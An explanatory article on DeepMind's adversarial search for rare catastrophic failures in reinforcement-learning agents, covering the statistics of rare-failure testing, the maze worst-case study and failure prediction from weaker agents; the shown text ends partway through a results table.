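# Adversarial search for rare catastrophic failures of reinforcement-learning agents at DeepMind

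## Why a good average score can hide a rare disaster

Adversarial failure search is a way of testing artificial agents, which are trained computer systems that choose actions step by step, such as a program that steers a car or keeps a simulated body upright. The usual test runs the agent on randomly chosen situations and reports its average score. An adversarial search looks for the situations in which the agent does worst. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published two such studies. Avraham Ruderman and colleagues altered mazes until agents that on average navigated as well as people could no longer find the goal. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a second system to predict where an agent would fail and used its predictions to choose what to test. Both studies address a weakness of random testing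 that comes largely from arithmetic.

### How an agent learns, and how testers score it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In recent systems the policy is a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings over many thousands of attempts to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Most of this happens in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage.

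*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), also from DeepMind, provides a small example. An agent moves on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. An agent that reaches the goal in 12 steps scores 50 − 12 = 38 points.

An episode is one complete run. The initial condition is whatever the tester can set before the episode begins. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, it was the shape of the track for driving and the starting pose of the body for a simulated humanoid. The simulator normally draws initial conditions from a probability distribution called the environment distribution, so some tracks come up often and others hardly ever. Chance also enters after the start, through the agent's own choices and through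 the simulator, and the tester neither sees nor controls this randomness. The same agent on the same track may therefore crash once and finish safely the next time.

Developers usually test a trained agent by drawing fresh initial conditions from the environment distribution, running an episode from each and averaging the scores. This is average-case evaluation by random testing, which the DeepMind researchers call vanilla Monte Carlo (VMC), and it suits most purposes. But suppose the grid agent scores 38 in 999 episodes out of 1,000, and in the other one wanders until time runs out and scores −100. Its mean is 37.86, so anyone comparing it with an agent that always scores 38 would overlook the difference. That is fine if the failed episode means only a little wasted time, but the mean is the wrong measure if that episode stands for a robot falling down a flight of stairs.

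Uesato and colleagues therefore ignore the score and record only whether each episode ends in a catastrophic failure, which is an outcome the tester has defined as unacceptable. They counted any collision with a wall as a catastrophic failure for the car, and any fall for the humanoid. The failure probability, p, is the chance that an episode with a randomly drawn initial condition ends in a catastrophic failure.

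The failure probability p is also an average, so agents with the same p can fail in different ways. Two driving agents might each crash in one episode out of 100,000. The first might have that same small chance of crashing on every track, while the second might crash every time on one track in 100,000 and never on the others. Random testing cannot easily tell them apart, but an engineer could find, reproduce and perhaps repair the second agent's defect. If that track were a real road, anyone living there would face the defect every day. Worst-case analysis looks for such defects by searching for the initial conditions in which an agent does worst.

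### How many clean episodes are enough

If an agent has probability p of failing in any one episode, it gets through N independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p this is very nearly e^(−pN), which depends only on pN, the expected number of failures.

| Episodes run | Failures expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/p | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 0.7/p | 0.7 | 49.7% |
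| 1/p | 1 | 36.8% |
| 2/p | 2 | 13.5% |
| 3/p | 3 | 5.0% |
| 4.6/p | 4.6 | 1.0% |

If an agent has a small probability p of failing in each episode, a tester needs about 0.7/p episodes for an even chance of seeing a failure. After 2/p episodes, the chance of having seen none is about 13.5%. Halving the failure probability doubles the number of episodes needed for the same chance of seeing a failure.

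The tester does not know p, so they use the formula in reverse. They choose a limit L for the failure probability and find the number of episodes N that an agent exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing without a failure. Setting (1 − L)^N equal to 0.05 gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L). For small L this is about 3/L, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − L) is about −L. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 episodes therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. The 95% confidence means that an agent at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this agent has a 95% probability of being safe. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/L episodes.

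In an early workshop version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues reported that the humanoid agent, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 150,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had a more than 99% chance of showing no falls. Even a test as long as training would have missed the problem about one time in seven, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would have required about 450,000 episodes. Developers commonly run far fewer episodes in testing than in training.

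The same calculation requires far more testing for real vehicles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the no-failure formula to road deaths. American drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because the test would have to continue until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, this means 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock point out that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

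All of this holds only if the test episodes come from the same distribution as the situations the agent will meet in use, and the agent stays the same throughout. Strictly speaking, an engineer who repairs the agent after a failure has a new agent and must start counting episodes again.

### A car whose crash outweighs 100 million good miles

Uesato and colleagues open their argument with an example that weighs these probabilities by the harm a failure does. A company that makes self-driving cars decides that one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. Each mile counts as an episode, worth +1 if it goes well and −10^8 if the car crashes. If p is the probability of a crash, the expected value of a mile is (1 − p) − 10^8 × p, which falls to zero when p is about 10^−8, or one crash in 100 million miles. A car that crashes more often than that does more harm than good.

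Uesato and colleagues say that the company would need to test-drive the car for at least 10^8 miles. A car exactly at the limit of one crash per 10^8 miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without crashing, so 95% confidence that a car is within the limit would take about 3 × 10^8 miles without a crash.

A car that crashes once in 10 million miles, ten times too often, has an expected value of about −9 per mile. If the company tests it for a million miles, there is a 90% chance that it never crashes and averages exactly +1 per mile, the best possible score. Once customers have driven the same car for 100 million miles, the company should expect ten crashes. Pushmeet Kohli, the paper's last-named author, gave an everyday example in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*. Someone who drives one kilometre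 without a seat belt will very probably arrive, but the person who completes a drive around the world will be the one who wore a seat belt.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If there had been no serious crashes over that distance, the record would have supported the one-in-100-million limit with about 93% confidence, just short of the usual 95%. But the company's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, whoever was at fault. That is roughly one per 100 million miles, compared with 21 per 100 million for human drivers on comparable roads, though with only three crashes the true rate could be nearly three times as high. Waymo also drove these miles after deployment, with passengers on board and other people on the streets. A simulator removes the danger and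 much of the expense, but an agent that fails once in 100 million simulated episodes is just as hard to catch by random testing.

### Why the usual guarantee gives way

Given these numbers, it may seem odd that researchers trust averages from a few hundred episodes. They have a good reason. As Uesato and colleagues observe, an agent is easy to evaluate when its rewards and penalties are tightly bounded, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample means, shows why. Suppose that every episode's score lies between a and b. Then the chance that the mean of N independent episodes misses the true mean by t or more is at most

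2 × exp(−2N t² / (b − a)²).

Running N = 1.84 × (b − a)² / t² episodes is enough to push this chance below 5%. In many reinforcement-learning tasks the scores are tightly bounded, say between −1 for bad behaviour and +1 for good. The range b − a is then 2, and about 740 episodes are enough to estimate the true mean to within 0.1 with at least 95% probability. The guarantee holds for any agent and any environment with scores in that range.

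However, the number of miles required grows with the square of the range, b − a. In the car example, one outcome is 100 million units worse than the rest, so b − a is about 10^8 and its square is about 10^16. The inequality therefore requires about 1.8 × 10^16 miles to guarantee an estimate of the value of a mile to within 1 unit, the accuracy needed to decide whether to deploy the car. The mere possibility of one very bad outcome makes the guarantee worthless in practice, even though ordinary driving is unchanged.

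Such a car needs far less testing than the figure of 10^16 suggests. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it must also cover cars that crash half the time, whose scores would vary widely. If crashes really are as rare as one in 10^8 miles, the scores vary far less than the range permits, and an ordinary calculation from their variance gives about 4 × 10^8 miles for the same accuracy. That is reasonably close to the 300 million from the no-failure formula. The inequality therefore explains why a habit that works for bounded rewards stops being safe, but the amount of random testing realistically needed is a small multiple of 1/p, which is still too much for a car.

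### What image recognition had already shown

By 2018, image recognition had provided vivid evidence that a system with an excellent average score can still fail terribly in the worst case. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a photograph of a sloth. A neural network identifies the animal with more than 99% confidence. When a calculated pattern of noise changes each pixel by less than 1% of its brightness range, the network labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. Altered inputs like this are called adversarial examples. Random noise of the same strength would seldom have this effect; the attacker calculates which small changes most raise the score of the wrong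 answer.

Researchers then proposed many defences, but Kohli and colleagues recount that many networks that appeared robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. A search that finds no failure is therefore only as reassuring as the search was good, and this applies to agents as much as to images. The original problem also remains. *Position* (2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes slow progress even on small perturbations of this kind and blames this partly on careless evaluation.

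Failures are easier to recognize in a simulated agent than in an image classifier, but harder to find. When someone alters a picture heavily, a person may have to judge what the correct label now is, so most research kept to tiny changes. In a simulator, this judgment is rarely needed because it is clear whether the car has hit the wall. Uesato and colleagues looked for failures among initial conditions that the environment distribution itself produces, so the tester doesn't need to assume a malicious attacker. But a good agent almost never fails, which leaves very little information to guide the search. The researchers therefore learned from weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often.

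Kohli came to DeepMind from Microsoft Research in about 2017, and he told Wiblin and Harris that his first concern there became making machine learning robust enough to use safely. He said the team he led aimed to stress-test systems, train them to meet their specifications, and prove mathematically that they do. The team worked closely with a separate DeepMind team working on the safety of much more powerful future systems. In March 2019 Kohli and colleagues listed the members of the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group as Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang.

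The work on agents also involved people outside this group. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which Uesato and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019, has nine authors, but only Uesato, Dvijotham and Kohli appear on the list of members. Ruderman, the first author of the maze study, was among the other six.

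## The maze study: agents that match humans on average and fail in simple mazes

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues chose a task at which trained agents had recently matched people on average. The agent has to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze while seeing only what is in front of it, as in a first-person video game. A program called the generator builds the mazes at random. The researchers suspected that the kinds of maze the generator tends to build had left gaps in what the agents learned, and they looked for those gaps by changing the mazes.

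### What navigation agents could do by 2018

In 2016 Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to navigate mazes in DeepMind Lab, a simulator built on the engine of the video game Quake III Arena, and the agents came close to human scores. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018) describes the task. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, then reappears at a random place in the maze and has to find the goal again, as often as it can before time runs out. An agent that remembers the maze should be quicker on later visits, so Mirowski and colleagues divided the time it took to find the goal first by the average time it took to return. An agent that needs 60 seconds at first and 20 seconds on later visits has a ratio of 3, while an agent that is no quicker on later visits has a ratio of 1.

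A good ratio in a familiar maze does not show that the agent can find its way around a new one. The 2018 paper tested this by randomizing more and more of the task. In the easiest stage, the starting point, goal and map were the same in training and testing. In the hardest, all three varied, and agents trained on 1,000 random maps were tested on 100 they had never seen. The agents could gather and use information about maps they had trained on, but this ability did not carry over to new maps. Agents can also memorize solutions to a large collection of training mazes, even random ones, so two agents with the same perfect training score can perform very differently on new mazes. Adding randomness to the environment does not necessarily prevent or reveal this memorization.

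One remedy is to generate a new maze for every episode, so that memorizing layouts no longer helps. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) used a DeepMind Lab level of this kind, "Explore Goal Locations Large". The simulator also randomizes the look of the walls at the start of each episode. The agent then has 1,800 steps, each repeating the chosen action four times, for a total of two minutes of play. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and reappears at another random place in the maze. The simulator picks the starting point and the goal independently, so they are sometimes in the same room, and then the agent hardly has to navigate.

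"Human-level" performance at such a task means only that the agent's average score is close to a person's, so the agent may still never reach the goal in rare mazes. Whether an agent performs at human level also depends on which mazes the tester uses. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, a 2023 conference paper, introduced random mazes designed to test memory and reported that the agents of the time succeeded in small mazes but fell short of a recorded human player in large ones.

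### How a search over mazes works

Let R(m) be the agent's expected reward in maze m, meaning its average over many episodes in that maze. Average-case evaluation estimates the mean of R(m) over the mazes the generator produces. Ruderman and colleagues instead searched for mazes where R(m) is as low as possible.

As Kohli and colleagues explain, the researchers searched for mazes using derivative-free optimization, which needs only the score of each candidate it tries. The pixel-by-pixel calculation that fools image classifiers does not work for a maze, because a wall is either there or not, and its effect on the reward depends on the simulator and on hundreds of the agent's decisions. Testing every maze would take too long. A small maze with 50 possible wall positions has 2^50 layouts, about 10^15, and testing a thousand per second would take more than 35,000 years.

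Richard Everett, the second author of the maze study, was working on a similar problem at the University of Oxford. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), by Everett, Cobb and colleagues, describes evolution strategies, a common family of derivative-free methods. Applied to mazes, such a method would start with a batch of layouts, run the agent several times in each and average the rewards. It would discard the mazes in which the agent did well and copy the others with slight changes, such as an added or moved wall. These copies would form the next batch, and the process would repeat until the reward stopped falling.

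This works best when the score falls gradually. If moving one wall lowers the agent's reward from 100 points to 70, the search has found a promising direction long before the agent fails outright. If the search records only whether the agent failed, it has nothing to guide it until the first failure. This is one reason Uesato and colleagues, who counted only crashes and falls, trained a failure predictor in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.

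Minimizing the reward can also produce useless mazes. The worst maze has a wall around the goal, so every agent scores zero. A tester has to reject such layouts, and a simple path-finding program can find them by checking whether any route to the goal exists. Everett and colleagues likewise added a processing step to ensure that every world their method generated was valid.

Luck is harder to rule out, because any search that keeps the worst results will include mazes where the agent failed by chance. If an agent fails in 5% of episodes whatever the maze, and a tester runs it twice in each of 1,000 mazes, it will fail both times in about 2.5 of them (1,000 × 0.05²), even though those mazes are no harder than the others. The tester can correct for this by running the agent again in the selected mazes and counting only the new episodes. If the agent fails in all 20 new episodes in a maze, the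 tester can be 95% confident that it fails there at least 86% of the time, because an agent with a lower failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 20.

### Where the failures lie, and what happens when walls come down

Ruderman and colleagues found mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal at all. Kohli and colleagues illustrate the result with a histogram of maps, grouped by the probability that the agent fails in each one, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Nearly all the maps are near the low end, but a small fraction are close to 1. Kohli and colleagues add that random sampling almost never finds a map with a high failure probability, whereas the adversarial search shows that such maps exist.

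On some maps the agents fail with probability near 1, so they resemble a car that crashes every time on one particular track more than a car with the same small chance of crashing on every track. Something about the maze causes the failures, and a tester can reproduce them at will.

The low reward alone would not prove a defect, because a long, winding route to the goal lowers even a perfect player's score. If the quickest route takes 50 seconds, nobody can reach the goal more than twice in two minutes. A search for low rewards will tend to find such mazes, so Ruderman and colleagues needed a way to tell a hard maze from a weak agent. Later methods that generate mazes for training deal with this problem by comparing the agent with a second agent in the same maze.

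Ruderman and colleagues found that the agents still failed with high probability after many of the walls were removed. Removing a wall cannot make the shortest route to the goal longer, since every route that was open before is still open, so the length of the route is not a good explanation for these failures. They describe some of the mazes in which agents failed as "surprisingly simple". Kohli and colleagues show one beside a normal maze. The agent finds its way through the complicated layout of the normal maze but fails in the very simple one.

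Programmers use much the same procedure when a large file crashes their software. They delete parts of the file as long as the crash persists, because a shorter file leaves fewer possible causes. With a maze, a tester can remove one wall at a time, run the agent again and put the wall back if the failure disappears. The remaining walls are the ones that matter to the failure, and an engineer can watch how the agent behaves near them.

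The failures in mazes with few walls are good evidence that the agents lacked some ability that their average scores had suggested they had. Removing walls may make the goal harder to find even when the shortest route is short, because the agent does not know where the goal is and may have more places to look and fewer landmarks. But these difficulties would have to be severe to keep a capable navigator from reaching the goal even once, episode after episode.

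### Why different agents fail in the same mazes

Ruderman and colleagues then tested other agents on the mazes that had caused failures. The failures transferred, even to agents with significantly different architectures, meaning different arrangements of the layers and memory inside the neural network. This also helps to rule out luck, because a maze that the search had picked after a few unlucky episodes probably wouldn't defeat a second agent.

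The agents' shared failure suggests a shared cause, plausibly their training. If one network's design were to blame, agents with a different design should usually have avoided the failure. The researchers had asked whether the distribution of mazes contains important biases, and such a bias would affect every agent that learned from it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later showed how this can happen when researchers deliberately bias the training mazes. The agent had to reach a piece of cheese in a two-dimensional maze, and during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The reward was correct throughout, but nothing in training had rewarded the agent for distinguishing "go to the cheese" from "go to the upper right", and it learned the wrong goal. In a second experiment,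 the researchers trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. These agents learned to value keys for themselves, although only opening chests earned a reward.

Nobody deliberately introduced a bias into DeepMind's mazes, so the nature of any bias is harder to establish. The failures transfer between agents, which could mean that the training mazes had a gap or that the failing mazes confuse any agent that sees only what is in front of it. The agents still fail after walls are removed, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. An experimenter could test the two explanations by training the same network on mazes from a different generator and then running it in the failing mazes. If it succeeded, the original training mazes would be the cause of the failures.

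Transfer makes failures easier to find, because a maze found through a long search on one agent can be used to test the next. It also makes combining agents a weaker safeguard. Suppose that three agents each fail in 1% of mazes and that an engineer combines them so that the system fails only when all three do. If their failures were independent, the system would fail in one maze out of a million (0.01³). If they all fail in the same mazes, it fails in 1%, the same rate as a single agent. Combining models can still help in some settings. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes experiments by Zac Kenton and colleagues in which an ensemble of several models helped agents avoid catastrophes in new gridworlds. A separate classifier that learned to recognize catastrophes and blocked the actions leading to them also helped. An engineer has to check that the members of an ensemble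 fail in different situations, rather than rely on the number of members.

### Putting the failing mazes into training

Ruderman and colleagues hoped that finding failures automatically would help researchers develop more general and robust agents. The simplest way to use a failing maze is to train on it. Ordinary training does little to fix rare failures. If one kind of maze comes up once in 100,000 episodes, learning to solve it raises the agent's average reward by about 0.001%. In ten million training episodes, the agent sees that kind of maze about 100 times, and adjustments that help in the other 9,999,900 episodes easily outweigh what it learns from those 100. If such mazes made up 10% of the training set, the agent would see them a million times instead.

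But success in the added mazes would prove little, because networks memorize easily. A fair test needs mazes that cause failures and that the agent has not trained on. The tester should also rerun the whole search on the retrained agent, because the repair may have missed other weaknesses or created new ones. Since the training mix has changed, the agent may also score lower on ordinary mazes than it did before.

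Everett and colleagues made an early attempt to change training in this way, although not with the DeepMind mazes. They used worlds from a hand-written generator to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each world into a short list of numbers and rebuild the world from the list. A search can then change the numbers instead of individual walls or bends in a track. In a racing game, the agent earned points for speed along the track, lost 0.2 points per step and lost 300 for leaving the track. The worst tracks the search found had sharp corners, while short tracks without them gave the highest rewards.

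The researchers then used the results to alter the mix of worlds for a second round of training, and the agents' behaviour changed. In one environment, where several agents gathered resources, the researchers aimed for less conflict and more equality. A search over environments can therefore influence what agents learn as well as how testers judge them. To show that an agent had become robust, however, the researchers would have needed to run a new, equally thorough search and find fewer bad worlds.

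Training against altered environments has remained a small part of robustness research. In 2019, when Ruderman presented the maze study at a workshop on safe machine learning, 14 of the 35 accepted papers dealt with adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of that field, urged researchers there to look beyond small changes to individual inputs, according to Krakovna, who helped to organize the workshop. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) still found few studies that considered changes to the environment. Their defence first trains the agent on examples of what to do, using supervised learning, so that it does not fail catastrophically when adversarial training begins.

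### Whether the failing mazes are ones the agent would ever meet

A search that only minimizes reward may leave the set of mazes on which the agents trained and end with layouts that the generator would hardly ever build, or could not build at all. A failure on such a layout shows that the agent generalizes poorly to unfamiliar mazes, but not how often it fails in its normal environment. Each maze contributes to the failure probability p in proportion to how often it comes up, so a maze that never comes up contributes nothing, even if the agent always fails there. In the misplaced cheese example, the cheese was always in the corner during training, so the agent's failure probability on the training distribution could be close to zero.

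The removal of walls is the best evidence that the mazes are not too hard, but it also strengthens this objection. If the generator usually builds dense mazes, a nearly empty one may be as unfamiliar to the agent as an extremely complicated one. It looks simple to a person, but a network trained on thousands of complicated mazes may never have learned what to do in an open space.

How rare a failure is depends on how often the generator produces any maze that causes it, not on the probability of one particular maze. If a generator chose independently and with equal probability whether to put a wall in each of 50 places, every layout would have a probability of about 10^−15, including the ordinary ones. Random testing can limit how common the failure-causing mazes could be. If a tester draws 10,000 mazes and the agent fails consistently in none of them, then by the no-failure formula such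 mazes make up less than about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never found maps with high failure probabilities. The maze study therefore gives no reason to think that the agents' average scores were wrong, or that the agents failed often on the mazes those averages were meant to cover.

Researchers can design a search to stay closer to familiar worlds. Everett and colleagues searched among worlds rebuilt by a network trained on the generator's output, which should make familiar kinds of worlds more likely but does not guarantee them. Uesato and colleagues applied a stricter limit, looking for failures only among initial conditions from the environment distribution.

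The objection limits what we can conclude about p from the maze study, but Ruderman and colleagues wanted to find ways in which agents had failed to generalize. A maze outside the training distribution is a legitimate test for that purpose. Their case rests on the fact that engineers invent the training distribution. The program that builds the mazes reflects choices about how many walls to place and where, and nobody believes that the buildings a robot might enter follow the same rules. Kohli and colleagues similarly count failures "which arise naturally", for example through a lack of generalization, among those a tester should look for.

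Recent work on simulated robots supports this concern. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) observe that navigation policies often overfit to the structure of their training environments. They compared four map generators, which produced sparse layouts, mazes, graph-based maps and maps made by an algorithm called Wave Function Collapse. They trained five navigation policies, each with three random seeds, and tested them on 1,000 maps from each generator. All the maps were navigable, so an impossible map could not explain a failure. Transfer between generators was strongly asymmetric, so training on one kind of map may prepare an agent well for another kind but not the reverse. A developer who tests an agent only on maps from the generator used in training would miss this asymmetry.

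In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers also varied the size of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The larger the region, the more likely the agent was to go for the cheese when it appeared elsewhere. The paper therefore suggests more varied training environments as one possible remedy, along with changes to what the network tends to learn by default. This is also why it matters whether a failing maze lies inside the distribution. If the generator produces such mazes, an engineer needs to know how often, because they add to the agent's everyday risk. If it never does, the engineer has to decide whether the agent might meet them in use. If it might, the engineer should change the generator before anyone relies on averages over its mazes.

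## Learning where an agent will fail from its weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues drew every test case from the environment distribution, so any failure they found could also have happened in ordinary use. But their search had to find the few starting points, among millions of harmless ones, from which a well-trained agent still crashes or falls. To find them, they used a failure predictor trained on the mistakes the agent made while it was still learning.

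### What a perfect predictor would allow

Let x be an initial condition, such as the shape of a track, and let Z stand for everything that chance decides during the episode. The failure indicator c(x, Z) is 1 if the episode ends in a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. If a tester runs the same x many times, Z differs from run to run, and the share of runs that fail approaches

f*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1).

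This function is the ideal failure predictor, which *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* calls the adversarial value function (AVF). Its average over the environment distribution is the failure probability p, but its value at a particular x can be far above p. For example, a car that crashes in one out of 1,000 episodes overall may crash in one out of five episodes on a certain track.

Failure search aims to find one failure in as few episodes as possible. A tester who knew f* could do no better than to pick the x with the highest failure probability, f*(x), and rerun it until the agent failed. Call that probability M. Each run draws a fresh Z, so earlier episodes without a failure make no difference, and the next episode fails with probability at most M whichever x the tester chooses. Every strategy therefore has a probability of at least (1 − M)^k of going k episodes without a failure. Repeating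 the riskiest x achieves this minimum and takes 1/M episodes on average, or five if M is 0.2.

In practice the tester has only an approximation, f, which may give its highest score to a track that the agent always handles. A tester who kept running that track would never see a crash. The search therefore has to try different initial conditions, and it also needs a reasonably good f.

### Why the final agent supplies too little data

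The finished agent fails too rarely to provide the data needed to train a neural network as f. The typical humanoid in these experiments fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 200,000 episodes from many initial conditions and recorded which ones failed should expect about two falls, too few for a network to learn what makes a pose risky.

The cross-entropy method, a standard technique for studying rare events, has the same difficulty. It draws a batch of cases, keeps those with the worst outcomes, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and draws again, so that bad outcomes become more common with each round. If the only signal is whether the agent failed, the method has nothing to guide it until the first failure, and a batch of 1,000 humanoid episodes has a 99% chance of containing no falls. In the workshop version, presented as a talk at a 2018 workshop on security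 in machine learning, the researchers compare training a predictor on the finished agent to a single step of this method.

A tester can avoid the problem by recording how close each episode came to failure. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested agents that parked a car, drove a car and controlled a walking humanoid. They trained one predictor on pass or fail and another on a graded measure, and used each to guide the same search for 100 test cases. For the humanoid, the graded measure was how near its body came to the height that counts as a fall, and the search found 12 failures on average, compared with 3 using the pass-or-fail predictor. For driving, the measure was the car's largest distance from the centre of the track, and the search found 10 failures instead of 3. For parking, the measure was the length of the episode,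 and both searches found 3 failures, perhaps because a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its space.

A graded measure is therefore useful, but someone has to know the task well enough to define a near miss. Uesato and colleagues instead kept the yes-or-no signal and looked for agents that failed more often.

### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

The continuation approach learns to predict failures from weaker agents, which fail often, and uses what it learns to predict the failures of an agent that rarely fails. Getting the weaker agents needs no extra training, because an agent halfway through training is a weaker version of the final one. The humanoid's training also ran copies of the agent with different amounts of random noise added to their actions, and the noisier copies fell more often. The training log contains the initial condition and outcome of each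 episode.

Uesato and colleagues discarded episodes from the start of training, when an agent fails almost everywhere and its failures reveal little about any particular track or pose. They kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes. The predictor received each initial condition along with a number from 0 to 1 for how far training had progressed. For the humanoid, it also received the amount of noise. It therefore learned a function f(x, θ), where x is the initial condition and θ describes the version of the agent. To test the finished agent, one sets θ to that agent's values.

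An idealized case shows why this might work. Suppose that the failure probability factorizes as

f*(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of the initial condition and h(θ) the weakness of the agent. For illustration, let 99% of tracks be easy, with g = 0.001, and 1% hard, with g = 0.5. Let the weak agent have h = 1 and the strong one h = 0.01.

| Agent | Chance of failure on an easy track | Chance of failure on a hard track | Failures expected in 10,000 random episodes |
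|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1% | 50% | 60 |
| Strong | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.6 |

In 10,000 random episodes, the weak agent gets about 100 hard tracks and crashes on 50 of them, but it crashes on only 10 of the 9,900 easy ones. A network can learn this pattern without any examples of the strong agent failing. The strong agent would probably not crash in 10,000 random episodes, but hard tracks are still 500 times as risky for it as easy ones, because h multiplies both crash probabilities. A tester who runs it only on hard tracks can expect a crash every 200 episodes, compared with one in about 16,700 on random tracks, so finding a crash takes about 83 times fewer episodes.

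Real agents may not factorize this neatly, but because the predictor receives θ, it can learn that some difficulties disappear during training while others remain. The search works as long as the conditions the predictor ranks highest are among the riskiest for the final agent, even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate.

### The search and its two predictors

The search repeats three steps until the agent fails:

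1. Draw n initial conditions from the environment distribution.
2. Compute f for each of them and select the one with the highest value.
3. Run the agent once from that initial condition, and stop if it fails.

Computing the predictor f takes very little time compared with running an episode, so the tester can use a large n. Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. They did not tune these numbers, because a tester who has not yet found a failure has nothing to tune them on. Drawing a fresh sample every round protects the search against mistakes in f, since a harmless track that f wrongly ranks first will almost certainly not appear in the next draw. A smaller n makes the search more varied and less reliant on f.

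The two domains needed different networks. An ordinary network was enough for driving. It had four layers of 32 units, and its output was limited to between 0 and 1 so that it could be treated as a probability. Training took 4.5 minutes on one graphics processor.

Falls were so scarce for the best humanoid agents that the researchers chose a design that compares each new pose with remembered ones, a simplified version of what is called a differentiable neural dictionary. A small network converts the pose and the information about the agent into 16 numbers. The predictor then finds the 32 nearest training examples and gives each a weight w that shrinks with its distance d, as exp(−d²/2). The predicted chance of a fall is

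(b + total weight of the neighbours that fell) / (2b + total weight of all neighbours),

where b is a small constant learned in training. Suppose that b is 0.01, that the 32 neighbours have a total weight of 10 and that one of them, with a weight of 0.8, ended in a fall. The prediction is then 0.81/10.02, or about 8%. In this way a single recorded fall can raise the score of every similar pose. If no neighbour is close, all the weights are near zero and the prediction approaches 50%, the model's way of expressing ignorance. Where falls are rare, 50% is a very high score, so the search may also select poses simply because they are unfamiliar.

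The researchers chose the details of the predictor's design by checking its predictions on training data they had set aside, never by how well the search performed. Otherwise, they could have tuned the predictor to find failures they already knew about, which would have made the comparison with random testing unfair.

### A racing car and a standing humanoid

The driving agent controlled a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. It received 15 numbers describing its position, its speed and the nearby track, and its reward was proportional to its speed along the centre of the road. Hitting a wall ended the episode with a large penalty. Twelve numbers set the positions and curvatures of the points that defined each track, and the generator rejected tracks that crossed themselves. In each training run, five agents learned in parallel for about 270,000 episodes each.

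The researchers made the driving agents more reliable before testing them because they wanted failures to be rare, which is when a search has the least information to guide it. The agent sampled its actions from its policy's probabilities in training but always took the most likely action in testing, which roughly halved the failure probability. Training on tracks with sharper turns than normal reduced it about 20-fold. The harder tracks may also have helped the predictor, because they probably added many crashes on sharp bends to the training log.

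The humanoid had 21 degrees of freedom and had to stay on its feet in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It observed 67 numbers for the angles, speeds and positions of its joints, and earned more reward the higher it held its head. It counted as a fall if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. An episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, and training took about 275,000 episodes.

Each episode began in a different standing pose. Uesato and colleagues took the poses from 100,000 recorded runs of a separately trained agent. They discarded every run that ended in a fall and the first 10 seconds of the others, then drew moments at random from the rest, which gave about 60 million poses. The separately trained agent had passed through each pose without falling afterwards, so a fall from one of them shows a weakness of the agent under test rather than an impossible start. The agent under test also learned from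 1,000 demonstrations by the agent that had supplied the poses. These demonstrations provided half of the data in each learning update and cut the tested agent's failure rate about fourfold.

### How many episodes it took to find a failure

Uesato and colleagues tested five separately trained agents in each domain. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range across the five agents in brackets.

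| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
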